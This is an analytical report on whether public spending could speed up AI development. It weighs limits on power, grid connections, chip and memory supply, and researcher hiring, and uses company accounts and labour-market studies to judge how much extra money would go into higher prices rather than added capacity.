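Power could matter more if chip production grows as fast as Patel thinks possible. His upper limit of 200 gigawatts of chips a year in 2030 would need about 250 gigawatts of electricity, not counting spare capacity. Wood Mackenzie puts the world's yearly capacity to make gas turbines at 60 to 70 gigawatts, and utilities want many of those turbines. Engines, fuel cells, solar panels and batteries would have to provide most of the rest.

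### Delays that money can shorten

A buyer with cash can reserve equipment early. According to Patel, people who saw the power shortage coming bought turbine capacity between 2023 and 2025 and can now charge a premium for it. He says a large part of Google's 2026 capital spending went on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029. Utility Dive reports that Meta has a deal with the utility Entergy Louisiana for seven new gas plants, totalling 5.2 gigawatts, to serve one data-centre project. If a state offered to pay for the same things, it would mostly save these companies money.

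A state that ordered large turbines in late 2026 would probably have to wait until 2031 or 2032 for them or buy someone else's place in the queue. Buying a place might still help AI. Ehsan reports that about 80 percent of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are utilities and other traditional buyers, and only 20 percent are buying for data centres. AI companies could outbid many of those utilities, much as they outbid phone makers for memory.

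Households would then bear some of the cost. PJM's auction to secure enough generating capacity cost $14.7 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Works in Progress blames the slow connection queue for much of the increase, while PJM's independent market monitor attributes much of the rise in electricity bills to data centres, according to S&P Global.

Skilled workers are also scarce. Dwarkesh recalls that about 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at its peak. Building 100 gigawatts at once in the same way would take more than 400,000 workers, and he puts the number of American electricians at about 800,000. Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple, and thinks builders will save labour by shipping in large sections assembled in Asian factories. Higher pay can bring workers to a remote site within months, but somebody still has to train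 new electricians. Public money could help fund that training, because a company that pays for it may lose the worker to a competitor.

### Delays that need permission

Money helps much less with the grid connection. American grid operators generally study requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing, so a developer can't pay to go first. Utilities do ask data centres for financial commitments. According to the property firm JLL, cited by Latitude Media, these include million-dollar deposits, letters of credit and promises to pay for 85 percent of the requested power whether or not the customer uses it. A state could guarantee those payments for a company with weak credit, but engineers would still need to finish the studies.

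Changing the rules might save more time than paying for more equipment. Texas lets a power station connect before grid upgrades are ready if it agrees to switch off when the lines are full. This is a large part of why projects connect faster there than elsewhere. Works in Progress suggests auctioning places in a faster queue so that the most valuable projects go first. A state could then pay to connect sooner, but outbidding other developers would delay their projects unless the operator could also do more studies.

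On-site generators avoid the wait for a grid connection but still need air-pollution permits, and gas plants may need new pipelines. Local governments can also refuse the data centre itself. In August 2026 the newsletter Faster, Please! listed a Heatmap story about lawsuits calling data-centre moratoria unconstitutional. Moratoria were a serious enough obstacle for somebody to sue, but we can't infer from the lawsuits how many gigawatts were at stake. EnergyNow (2026) describes electricity bills as a political flashpoint before the midterm elections, even though some technology companies had promised that their data centres would not raise other customers' bills. Developers can offer a town money, but if it still refuses, they have to look elsewhere or find a government with the power to overrule it.

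### Projects that exist only on paper

Connection queues exaggerate how much developers will build. Some developers apply before they have customers, and others request connections in several places for one project. Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72 percent of the connection requests made since 2000. If developers withdrew the same share of the Texas data-centre requests, about 40 gigawatts would remain, still almost half of the grid's record demand. This is a rough estimate, because data-centre developers may be more or less likely to withdraw than past applicants.

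Long-range forecasts are no more certain. S&P Global reports estimates of data-centre demand in 2035 ranging from about 400 to more than 1,000 terawatt-hours, compared with about 100 now. Lovins (2025), an energy analyst who has long argued for efficiency, recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry expected information technology to need half the country's electricity by 2020. That forecast was badly wrong, and he warns that companies could now waste more than $100 billion on unneeded data centres and power supplies. Patel's on-site equipment might be easier to resell than a large power station, but a state that financed either would share the risk that it wouldn't be needed.

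Project records can also miss a real shortage. A developer who expects a five-year wait for power may never propose a site, or may propose a smaller one that opens on time, and neither would count as a delay. Conversely, a company that is still waiting for chips loses nothing when its power arrives late. The most useful figure would be the number of delivered chips sitting unused for lack of electricity. Queues, construction schedules and Nvidia's inventory figures don't include it.

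## Company accounts on who receives the extra spending

When buyers pay more for a scarce input, the extra money becomes someone's income. Company accounts show who received it and part of what they did with it. How recipients use the money matters because spending that only raises prices today can still add compute later, if suppliers invest their profits in new capacity.

### Where the money for one gigawatt goes

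In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Huang said that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity now costs about $60 billion, twice as much as about five years ago. Nvidia's own products account for about $40 billion of that with Rubin, up from $25 billion with Blackwell and $18 billion with Hopper. Part of the increase comes from Nvidia supplying more of the system, since Rubin can also include its general-purpose processors, more of its networking and a separate chip for fast responses.

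Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making what a company sells. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent in its 2028 fiscal year, roughly calendar 2027. The table combines that margin with Huang's figures, Patel's count of 55,000 3 nm wafers per gigawatt and Epoch AI's price of about $20,000 a wafer.

| Recipient | Per gigawatt | Per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
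| Builders, power-equipment makers and others | $20 billion | 33 cents |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $29 billion | 48 cents |
| Nvidia's suppliers | $11 billion | 18 cents |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers (part of the row above) | $1.1 billion | 2 cents |

Memory makers probably receive the largest part of the suppliers' other $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of AI chip component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025. ASML gets very little. Spread over their life of about a decade, its EUV tools add about $120 million to the cost of a gigawatt, or a fifth of a cent per dollar.

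These shares apply to a customer who buys Nvidia's full range. Google and Amazon avoid some of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. An extra dollar may go to different companies than the average dollar does, because a supplier that can't increase output this year can still raise prices.

### How much of the growth was price

The next table compares the latest quarterly results from NVIDIA and SK hynix (2026) with those for the same quarter of 2025. SK hynix reported an operating margin of 47 percent for that earlier quarter. Operating profit is what a company has left after paying for production, research, sales and administration.

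| | Nvidia | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $115.8 billion | 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) |
| Revenue growth in a year | 103% | 328% |
| Operating margin a year earlier | 63% | 47% |
| Operating margin now | 67% | 80% |
| Share of the added revenue that became operating profit | 71% | 90% |

*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports from SK Hynix's October earnings call that the company shipped about 10 percent more DRAM than in the previous quarter, while its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties. Price therefore accounted for roughly 70 percent of the growth in DRAM revenue. Some of the price increase reflects a shift towards the newest HBM, which costs more than older types.

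Over a full year, price mattered even more. SK Hynix expects the world's DRAM supply to grow by around 25 percent in 2027, about the same as in 2026. If its own output also grew by 25 percent in the year to September, its average price must have risen to about 3.4 times its earlier level to produce that revenue. This would imply a supply elasticity of about 0.18. The figure is rough because SK Hynix also sells flash memory and its product mix changed. Some of the growth in output would have happened without any price rise, so the true response to price was probably smaller.

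The increases surprised both brokers and Nvidia. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83 trillion won for the quarter, when brokers had forecast about 77 trillion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. A state that set its budget in dollars a year ahead could easily end up buying fewer chips than planned.

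Nvidia's growth came mostly from volume. At $25 billion a gigawatt, its data-centre revenue in the autumn of 2025 was equivalent to about two gigawatts of Blackwell systems. A year later, if Rubin provided about 20 percent of the total, as Nvidia had forecast, the company sold about four gigawatts. The number of gigawatts therefore nearly doubled, while higher revenue per gigawatt added only about 8 percent.

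Kress expects revenue to grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028. If every customer moved from Blackwell to a full set of Rubin products, revenue per gigawatt would rise by 60 percent, so the forecast would imply only about 6 percent more gigawatts. The increase in gigawatts will probably be larger, because Nvidia is already selling some Rubin systems and many customers won't buy the full set. Rubin also does far more computation per gigawatt. Nvidia claims 30 times the throughput per megawatt of its previous systems. This is a seller's figure, but even a small fraction of that gain would mean much more computation per dollar.

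Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in fiscal 2028. Kress forecast 70 percent growth instead, only because of limited supply, which she expects to remain a bottleneck at least until that fiscal year ends in January 2028. Nvidia's business with national AI projects, mostly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in the year to July. With supply this short, some of those projects probably got chips that other customers would have bought.

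### Why some suppliers charge more than others

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell similar products, and buyers bid against each other when memory is short. Memory makers know that a shortage can quickly turn into a glut, so they have a strong reason to earn what they can during the shortage. Samsung and Micron probably gain in much the same way as SK Hynix, although Samsung also makes phones, which become harder to sell when memory is expensive.

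Nvidia both loses and gains from these prices. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists a forecast gross margin of 71 to 72 percent for the quarter to January 2027, down from almost 75. Nvidia's own price increases take effect at the start of fiscal 2028, and Kress expects the margin to recover by about one percentage point.

That small recovery in margin would be enough to pass the whole increase in memory costs on to customers. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $100 that costs $25 to make, and more expensive memory raises the cost to $28.50. Its margin falls from 75 percent to 71.5 percent. Raising the price to about $103.60 brings the margin back only to 72.5 percent, but Nvidia again earns about $75 on each chip. The cloud company, or the lab that rents from it, pays the extra $3.60.

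TSMC and ASML have been restrained in raising prices. TSMC expects its sales to grow by 44 percent in 2026, less than half Nvidia's rate. Patel says that the price of an EUV tool will have risen from about $150 million to as much as $400 million by 2028, but that the tools' capabilities will have more than doubled over the same period. He thinks ASML has never raised prices by more than it improved the product.

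Patel doesn't fully explain this restraint. A sudden price rise could push TSMC's customers towards Intel or Samsung, but ASML has no such rival. Patel expects the cloud companies, chip designers and memory makers to keep the profits only until TSMC or ASML changes its policy, which either could do. If TSMC raised its prices, a state's chip subsidy might add to TSMC's profits instead of Nvidia's, without producing any more wafers. The incidence formula predicts that suppliers who can't expand will keep most of a subsidy, but not which of them will.

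### Gains from old contracts

Some of the gain goes to companies that reserved compute before it became scarce. In 2024, an H100 usually rented for about $2 an hour, compared with a cost that Patel estimated at $1.40. He thinks the rent would have fallen to about $1 by 2026 if suppliers could have made as many newer chips as people wanted. Instead, some labs signed new two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40.

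Who gains from higher rental prices depends on when the existing contract ends. A cloud company that rented out its H100s for two years can now charge the next tenant more for the same machines, but if it signed for five years, the current tenant keeps paying the old price. A lab renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each pays about $350 million a year less than a rival renting the same number at $2.40. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, has nearly all its compute on contracts longer than three years, so it can raise prices only on capacity it has yet to rent out.

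Labs may gain as well. Patel expected their margins to rise in 2026 because they had too little compute to serve everyone and would have to raise prices to deter some customers. Those margins help pay for more chips.

Old chips are about the worst thing for a state to rent in a shortage. Of the $2.40 hourly price, $1 is the owner's profit on a machine that already exists and that somebody else would have used. Spending on new chips would at least give the supplier a reason to build more.

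### How much profit becomes new capacity

SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, according to Ganglani. Meanwhile, its revenue has more than quadrupled. Its operating profit in the second and third quarters was about 144 trillion won, more than three times its planned capital spending for the whole year. It also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, partly from one-off gains on its stake in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia.

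Even after its investments, SK Hynix held about 99 trillion won (roughly $74 billion) more in cash than it owed in debt at the end of September, so it evidently isn't waiting for state money to build a fab.

SK Hynix says it will invest significantly more in 2027, when it opens the first fab at a new site in Yongin. Another fab, M15X, should reach full output by the end of 2026, and the company expects this and a newer production process to raise its DRAM shipments by about 25 percent in one quarter. But a memory fab takes about two years to build, so SK Hynix must have started M15X before most of the price increase. The profits of 2026 don't seem to have changed output much in the near term, since the company expects the industry's output to grow no faster in 2027 than in 2026.

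Its managers told analysts that more investment and more fabs don't necessarily mean more supply, partly because HBM uses so much factory capacity. They also had an incentive to say this, since shareholders fear another glut.

Long-term contracts may do more than profits to get fabs built. 董 reports that SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, with deposits and an agreed price range. Counting demand still under negotiation, the company considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029. A state that wanted some of the uncommitted capacity for 2027 or 2028 would therefore have to displace a customer already negotiating for it.

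Nvidia spends little on its own facilities and equipment. In the quarter to July, it spent $2.7 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets and returned nearly $26 billion to shareholders, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. This payout exceeded its free cash flow (the cash left from operations after such purchases) of $21 billion, though Nvidia also borrowed $25 billion in the quarter.

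But Nvidia owns no chip fabs, and its purchase commitments to suppliers affect capacity more than its own buildings do. These commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, and then to $390 billion by October. Of the $279 billion, $267 billion falls due by January 2029. A memory maker with orders like these can build with much less fear that demand will collapse. Still, the commitments are in dollars, so when memory prices double, the same number of chips requires twice the commitment. Some of the increase probably reflects higher prices rather than more memory.

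The largest profits also go to companies that don't make logic wafers. Dwarkesh noted in his interview with Patel that TSMC had invested about $100 billion over three years. Nvidia's operating profit in the latest quarter was $77.5 billion. If TSMC had charged more, it would have had some of that money to spend on fabs. It might not have built them any faster, since it would have waited just as long for cleanrooms and tools.

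These accounts don't show what would have happened at lower prices. SK Hynix might have invested 40 trillion won anyway, because its customers were offering five-year contracts, or it might have stayed as cautious as it was in 2023. Phone makers would also have kept more of their memory, leaving less for AI. High prices led some customers to order HBM with eight layers instead of twelve so that they could build more AI chips from a limited supply. An operating margin of 80 percent means that buyers paid far more than production cost, but some of the excess may have helped increase the number of AI chips built.

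### Whether private money could run out

So far suppliers have had more money than they could turn into capacity. Their customers are in a less comfortable position.

Stanciuc reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they now have to fund part of their spending from savings, lenders or shareholders. Both could end the shortfall by building less, so it isn't a sign that they are about to fail.

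The labs depend on outside money much more. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in its securities filing of November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spending that much would take about 22 years at its third-quarter rate of compute spending, so Anthropic is counting on very rapid growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is a short time, but $50 billion is also about what it had committed to spend on compute in 2026, not counting staff.

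Kress said in August that the labs were growing faster than their credit could support. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in them. It has also agreed with six large investment firms on financing arrangements meant to raise more than $500 billion from others. In addition, it guarantees up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations at a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio. Kress expects labs that rely on Nvidia's support to provide about a quarter of its business next year.

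A state guarantee would therefore replace some of what Nvidia already provides. Its possible advantage is that a state could back a lab's lease and let the lab use whichever chips it could get, whereas the Ohio site can host only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions.

These arrangements also make Nvidia's finances depend partly on OpenAI's. If AI revenue fell far short of expectations, OpenAI might miss its lease payments just as Nvidia's own sales were falling. Nvidia's obligations are capped at $105 billion, almost twice the $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities it held in July. They start in stages from fiscal 2029 and shrink as OpenAI pays. Nvidia says it could offer the computing capacity to other customers, but finding them would be harder in a general slump.

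By Nvidia's count, venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025. About 70 percent of such money goes on compute. By October, investor sentiment had worsened. SK Hynix, citing volatile markets, dropped a plan to sell shares in its American unit Solidigm, which wanted capital to expand production. SK Hynix had enough cash to keep financing the unit itself, but a young cloud company in the same position might have had to cancel its project.

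Investors could cut their spending somewhat before any chips went unsold. If customers want to buy twice as much from Nvidia next year, by value, and it can supply only 1.7 times as much, demand could fall 15 percent below those forecasts without affecting output. SK Hynix says that customers want more than twice what it can supply, so by its figures demand could fall by half. Both margins would be smaller if customers have inflated their orders. Even so, after a moderate cut in investment, a public buyer would still mostly be getting chips that someone else would have bought.

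Extra state money would have more effect if companies cut their own spending deeply. If the five companies planning up to $828 billion of capital spending halved it, the gap would be about $414 billion, or around 40 percent of the US defence budget. No government is likely to fill all of the gap quickly, but one could fill part of it, and each dollar would buy more than it does in a shortage. The money might do the most good by maintaining orders for new fabs and tools, so that memory makers don't cut investment as they did in 2023.

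In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose that the US government rescue the labs themselves if investors give up on them. The government could run their research as national laboratories and their computing as a public utility. Schneier and Sanders argue that the companies may never be profitable, even though many people find their models useful, because the models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and free competitors are only slightly behind.

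Readers commented on the essay that private buyers would take over the assets of failed labs, so taxpayers would not need to. They are probably right about existing data centres. Electricity for an H100 costs only 10 to 15 cents an hour, so a buyer who got the chips cheaply in a bankruptcy could keep them running at rents far below today's. The argument is weaker for capacity that doesn't exist yet, because a buyer who has just bought a failed lab's chips at a discount has little reason to order more at full price.

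The proposal is also not designed to bring AGI sooner. Schneier and Sanders call AGI a fanciful goal and want the public laboratories to limit how much computing goes into training. They would also bring the highest salaries into line with civil service pay and let dissatisfied researchers leave. Even if a rescue on those terms saved the chips, many of the people who know what to run on them could leave.

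## Labour-market studies on whether money adds researchers

A state that took over a lab or built a rival would need researchers as well as chips, and could try to attract them with higher pay. Studies of earlier research budgets generally find that extra money quickly raises the pay of existing scientists but takes years to add new scientists, unless they can come from abroad.

### Federal spending and scientists' pay

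Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared survey data on American scientists' wages with changes in federal research spending and found that pay rose significantly when the government spent more. Most research money goes on salaries, and people in other jobs can't quickly become physicists.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, examines the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5 percent. If employers' total spending on physicists also rose by 11 percent, more than half of the increase went into higher pay, and the rest could have bought about 4.5 percent more work. Private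 employers probably increased their spending by less, which would leave even less for extra work.

The differences between professions make it more likely that federal money caused the raises. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999) reports that in Goolsbee's data, which ran from 1968 to 1994, aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained the most. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not gain. A general economic boom would probably have helped both groups. The raises also affected companies with no federal contracts. A computer maker had to pay more to keep its electrical engineers, so it could afford less research.

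Postrel says that most of the money went into higher salaries. Goolsbee himself makes a milder claim, that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, the true effect is between two-thirds and about three-quarters of the usual estimate, and the government still got a substantial amount of research for its money.

Studies that compare subsidised companies with unsubsidised ones can easily miss a subsidy's effect on researchers' pay. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, explains that a large subsidy raises researchers' wages across the economy, so both groups pay more and the comparison doesn't show the increase.

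Staff pay is a much smaller share of an AI lab's budget than of the research budgets Goolsbee studied. If staff account for 20 percent of a lab's costs, doubling their pay raises total costs by 20 percent. A lab can therefore raise salaries a long way before it has to cut spending on chips. This makes it easier for a state to match researchers' pay, but also for private labs to raise it again.

### Paying for students instead of research

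Romer argued that if the number of researchers can't change, extra spending on them only raises their wages. He therefore wanted the government to pay for training more scientists, instead of only helping companies hire them.

Romer blamed universities for the weak response in the supply of scientists and engineers, arguing that universities with a fixed teaching staff discouraged students from studying science instead of moving money into it. Among white students entering American universities, 12 percent planned to study natural sciences and 9 percent engineering, but only 8 and 5 percent of graduates had degrees in these fields. In one sample of selective universities, 54 percent of students in advanced mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 percent in English.

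Students also knew little about their career prospects. Romer's assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned, and none answered in its application material or when asked again. People considering AI today have probably heard about the pay, so this obstacle matters less now. A shortage of teachers could still matter, since AI labs also hire professors.

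Romer's proposals were fairly cheap. He suggested paying universities about $1 billion a year to produce 100,000 more science and engineering degrees, or $10,000 for each additional graduate. He also proposed fellowships worth $20,000 a year for three years, which students could take to any graduate programme in these fields.

More recent work supports increasing the supply of skilled people, but mainly for the long run. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) rates research tax credits and direct public funding as the most productive policies in the short run, and a larger supply of skilled people as more important later. The short-run advice would make no sense if the number of researchers were fixed, but it can be right if extra money raises that number even slightly. Van Reenen warns in a 2022 lecture that training policies work more slowly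 than subsidies and that some graduates will take jobs outside research.

The supply of researchers can grow a great deal over decades. Van Reenen reports that South Korea had 6.3 researchers per thousand employees in 2001 and 15.3 in 2018. That increase took 17 years, which may be too long for a state trying to speed up AGI.

### What happened when Congress doubled the NIH budget

Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculate that this was a 76 percent increase after consumer inflation, or 66 percent after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research. Research costs therefore rose only about 6 percent more than consumer prices, so most of the extra money bought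 additional staff, equipment and other inputs.

Immigration helps explain why costs didn't rise more. The number of postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates) grew by 18 percent in the biological sciences. Much of the increase came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates abroad. The United States gained those with foreign doctorates quickly because other countries had already trained them.

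American students responded too. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, found that when biomedical scientists' relative wages rose by 1 percent, enrolment in graduate programmes rose by about 3.4 percent. For each additional student place that NIH funded, about one more student enrolled that year. But a biomedical doctorate often takes six years or more, so many of these students graduated just as the budget stopped growing. Since 2006, universities have generally produced more new PhDs than the growth in related jobs could absorb.

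It is harder to tell whether the money produced more science. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) used 1995, 2001 and 2003 surveys of American-trained PhDs, covering 3,669 biomedical postdocs. After the doubling, postdocs stayed longer in temporary jobs but on average didn't publish significantly more, although immigrants with permanent residence did.

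Freeman and Van Reenen cite another study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published. Neither result rules out that funding led to better papers, or to discoveries that took longer to appear.

The speed of the increase also caused problems. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 50 new people a year. If the government doubles the field over five years by adding 200 researchers a year, the field needs 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth, but only 100 a year after that. Training programmes would have to grow almost sixfold and then cut about two-thirds of their places.

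Similarly, by 2007 NIH's budget was 6.6 percent below its 2004 level after inflation, and the number of senior scientists leading research at NIH itself had fallen by 9 percent. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend slower growth and temporary funding to cover sudden cuts. A state in a hurry could reasonably accept more waste than they would, but it would need to promise researchers work after the initial rush if it wanted students to commit six years to training.

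### How many people can do frontier research

Estimates of the AI workforce depend heavily on how it is defined. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses job advertisements to estimate demand for people who design, train, scale or deploy AI systems, most of whom have never led the training of a frontier model.

A recruiter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* says only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. A ByteDance HR employee said the company's 2024 list of core researchers to recruit had a few hundred names. Recruiters profit when talent seems scarce, and neither person explained how they counted, but both describe a very small group.

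The group is small partly because few people get to practise. Researchers learn to manage a 10,000-chip training run by working on such a run, and few companies have that many chips. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes another recruiter who says only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. A new doctoral programme wouldn't provide this experience by itself. A state could let more people practise on large clusters, but in a shortage those chips would come from somebody else's research or customers.

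Total staff numbers are a poor measure of research capacity. According to a recruitment company's *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*, OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, and many of the planned hires were product staff and engineers.

### The bidding that Meta led

In summer 2025, Meta began hiring researchers from its rivals to build a new superintelligence lab. Meta hired eight from OpenAI in two weeks, according to IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026). In July, reports put Meta's signing bonuses as high as $100 million. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making offers on this scale, according to Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026). Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

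Company accounts give firmer figures. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which cites the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's British company had 110 employees in 2025. They received £87 million in pay and £168 million in shares, an average of £2.3 million each (about $3.1 million), up from £1.1 million a year earlier. The office also has sales and policy staff, so its researchers probably earned considerably more than the average.

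Pay in China also rose for researchers well below the top level. 智能涌现 quotes a researcher at a large technology company who says an ordinary AI researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (nearly $300,000), up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral students on internships in the most sought-after areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with about 10,000 a month two years earlier.

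### Whether high pay created researchers

Most of the visible hiring moved researchers from one employer to another. Huxiu cites figures from People in AI, which tracks the industry's staff, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, a net loss of seven, though it may have ended up with stronger researchers. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent, and their median tenure was only 0.8 years.

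The same was true of several prominent moves in 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures, left Google for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews.

Moving researchers between labs can still speed up research, because they bring knowledge of failed experiments, data mixtures and training methods that their old employers never published. 智能涌现 credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba, with helping ByteDance make rapid progress on models that handle images and video. If knowledge spreads this way, a state could help its own lab catch up with the leaders by hiring researchers. Hiring would help the leading lab less, because it has less to learn from the others.

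High pay also brought in some people from outside the large labs. *The Atlantic*, as cited by IT168, counted more than 80 professors whom Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had hired from American universities over several years. They came from mathematics, physics, economics and philosophy as well as computer science. Their moves added people to frontier AI but left universities with fewer professors to teach the next generation.

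We don't yet know how many students chose AI because of the salaries offered since 2025. If they respond as strongly as biomedical students did, the number could be large. But someone who started a doctorate in autumn 2025 will probably finish in 2030 or 2031, so current figures on job moves understate how many researchers high pay may eventually add.

### Faster and slower ways to add people

The table gives approximate delays. The doctoral figure comes from biomedical programmes, and the ranges for migration and retraining are rough estimates.

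| Source of researchers | Delay before useful work | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring from another lab | Weeks or months | The other lab loses them |
| Bringing trained researchers from abroad | A few months, if they can get visas | Another country loses them |
| Retraining physicists and mathematicians | Six months to two years | They need mentors, compute and practice |
| More doctoral places | Six years or more | Universities need supervisors |
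| More undergraduate places in science | About ten years, including a doctorate | Many graduates will choose other work |

Migration is the fastest way for one country to add trained people without taking them from its own labs. International students earned nearly 60 percent of American AI-related doctorates in the past decade, according to NSPC Batten (2026). The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) puts the share of non-citizens at nearly half. The figures may differ because the two sources define AI-related degrees differently. Letting more of these graduates stay would add researchers without creating new university places.

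Romer's figures show how strongly foreign students can respond. As American universities expanded their doctoral programmes in science and engineering between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for non-citizens.

Visa rules can make it easier or harder to hire researchers from abroad, at little public cost. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*, a wiki-style compilation, lists a rise in the H-1B work visa fee from $2,000–$5,000 to $100,000. The new fee would be about 3 percent of the annual cost of an employee at OpenAI's average London pay, but it could exceed a postdoc's annual salary at a university. Such a fee would therefore do more to stop people from gaining research experience than to stop frontier labs from hiring experienced researchers.

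Migration may let researchers who move do more, although it does not immediately increase the number of researchers in the world. A researcher who moves from a university with few chips to a lab with many can test far more ideas. But if chips are already short at the new lab, its other researchers will have fewer to use.

Retraining could add people to the field within a year or two, because physicists and mathematicians already know much of the mathematics and have research experience. The closest evidence comes from fellowships in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Many programmes could take more people, which suggests that they have trouble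 judging applicants or are reluctant to lower their standards. Few of these fellows will have worked on training frontier models by the time they finish.

Retraining physicists would be cheap compared with competing for established researchers. Paying 1,000 physicists $150,000 each to retrain for a year would cost $150 million, about as much as employing 50 people at OpenAI's average London pay. Most of the 1,000 would not become leading AI researchers, but the programme could be worthwhile if even a few dozen did. It would also have to pay for mentors and compute, and the chips would probably cost more than the stipends.

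### Why governments struggle to hire them

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American research group, argued in September 2024 that the US government should build its own AI systems, and that a public mission would attract more affordable staff. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood replied that affordable AI staff do not exist. He had worked as a contractor in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, so he knew both sectors but had a professional interest in the private one.

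Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Lockwood notes that leading AI researchers would have to earn more than the US president, and that politicians would struggle to defend this. Even if Congress allowed it, a government couldn't easily copy the way labs pay. Shares made up about two-thirds of the average package at OpenAI's British company, and they could be worth far more if the company grows. A government would have to offer cash instead, or hire through a company it partly owned.

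Lockwood thinks pay alone would not be enough, because strong researchers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He describes government as slow because it works by consensus. Budget disputes can also shut down agencies and leave expensive chips idle. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a Washington think tank, describes mass dismissals of US government scientists during the Trump administration's first year back in office. Those dismissals gave scientists another reason to hesitate to work for the government.

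Some evidence supports Vanderbilt. Romer cites a study by Scott Stern, which found that people with doctorates accept substantially lower pay if they can keep doing science. But AI researchers can earn millions at a private lab while still doing science, so a public mission would have to make up for a much larger pay gap. Even Anthropic seems to find it hard to rely on its mission. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money.

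Lockwood sees some room for government action, pointing to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, national laboratories that contractors run for the US government. A state could use a similar arrangement for AI and let the contractor set salaries and hire more quickly. Even then, it would mostly be recruiting from private labs. At $3.1 million each, 500 researchers would cost about $1.6 billion a year. A rich state could easily afford that, but the labs could also afford to make counter-offers.

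### Whether people or compute limit research

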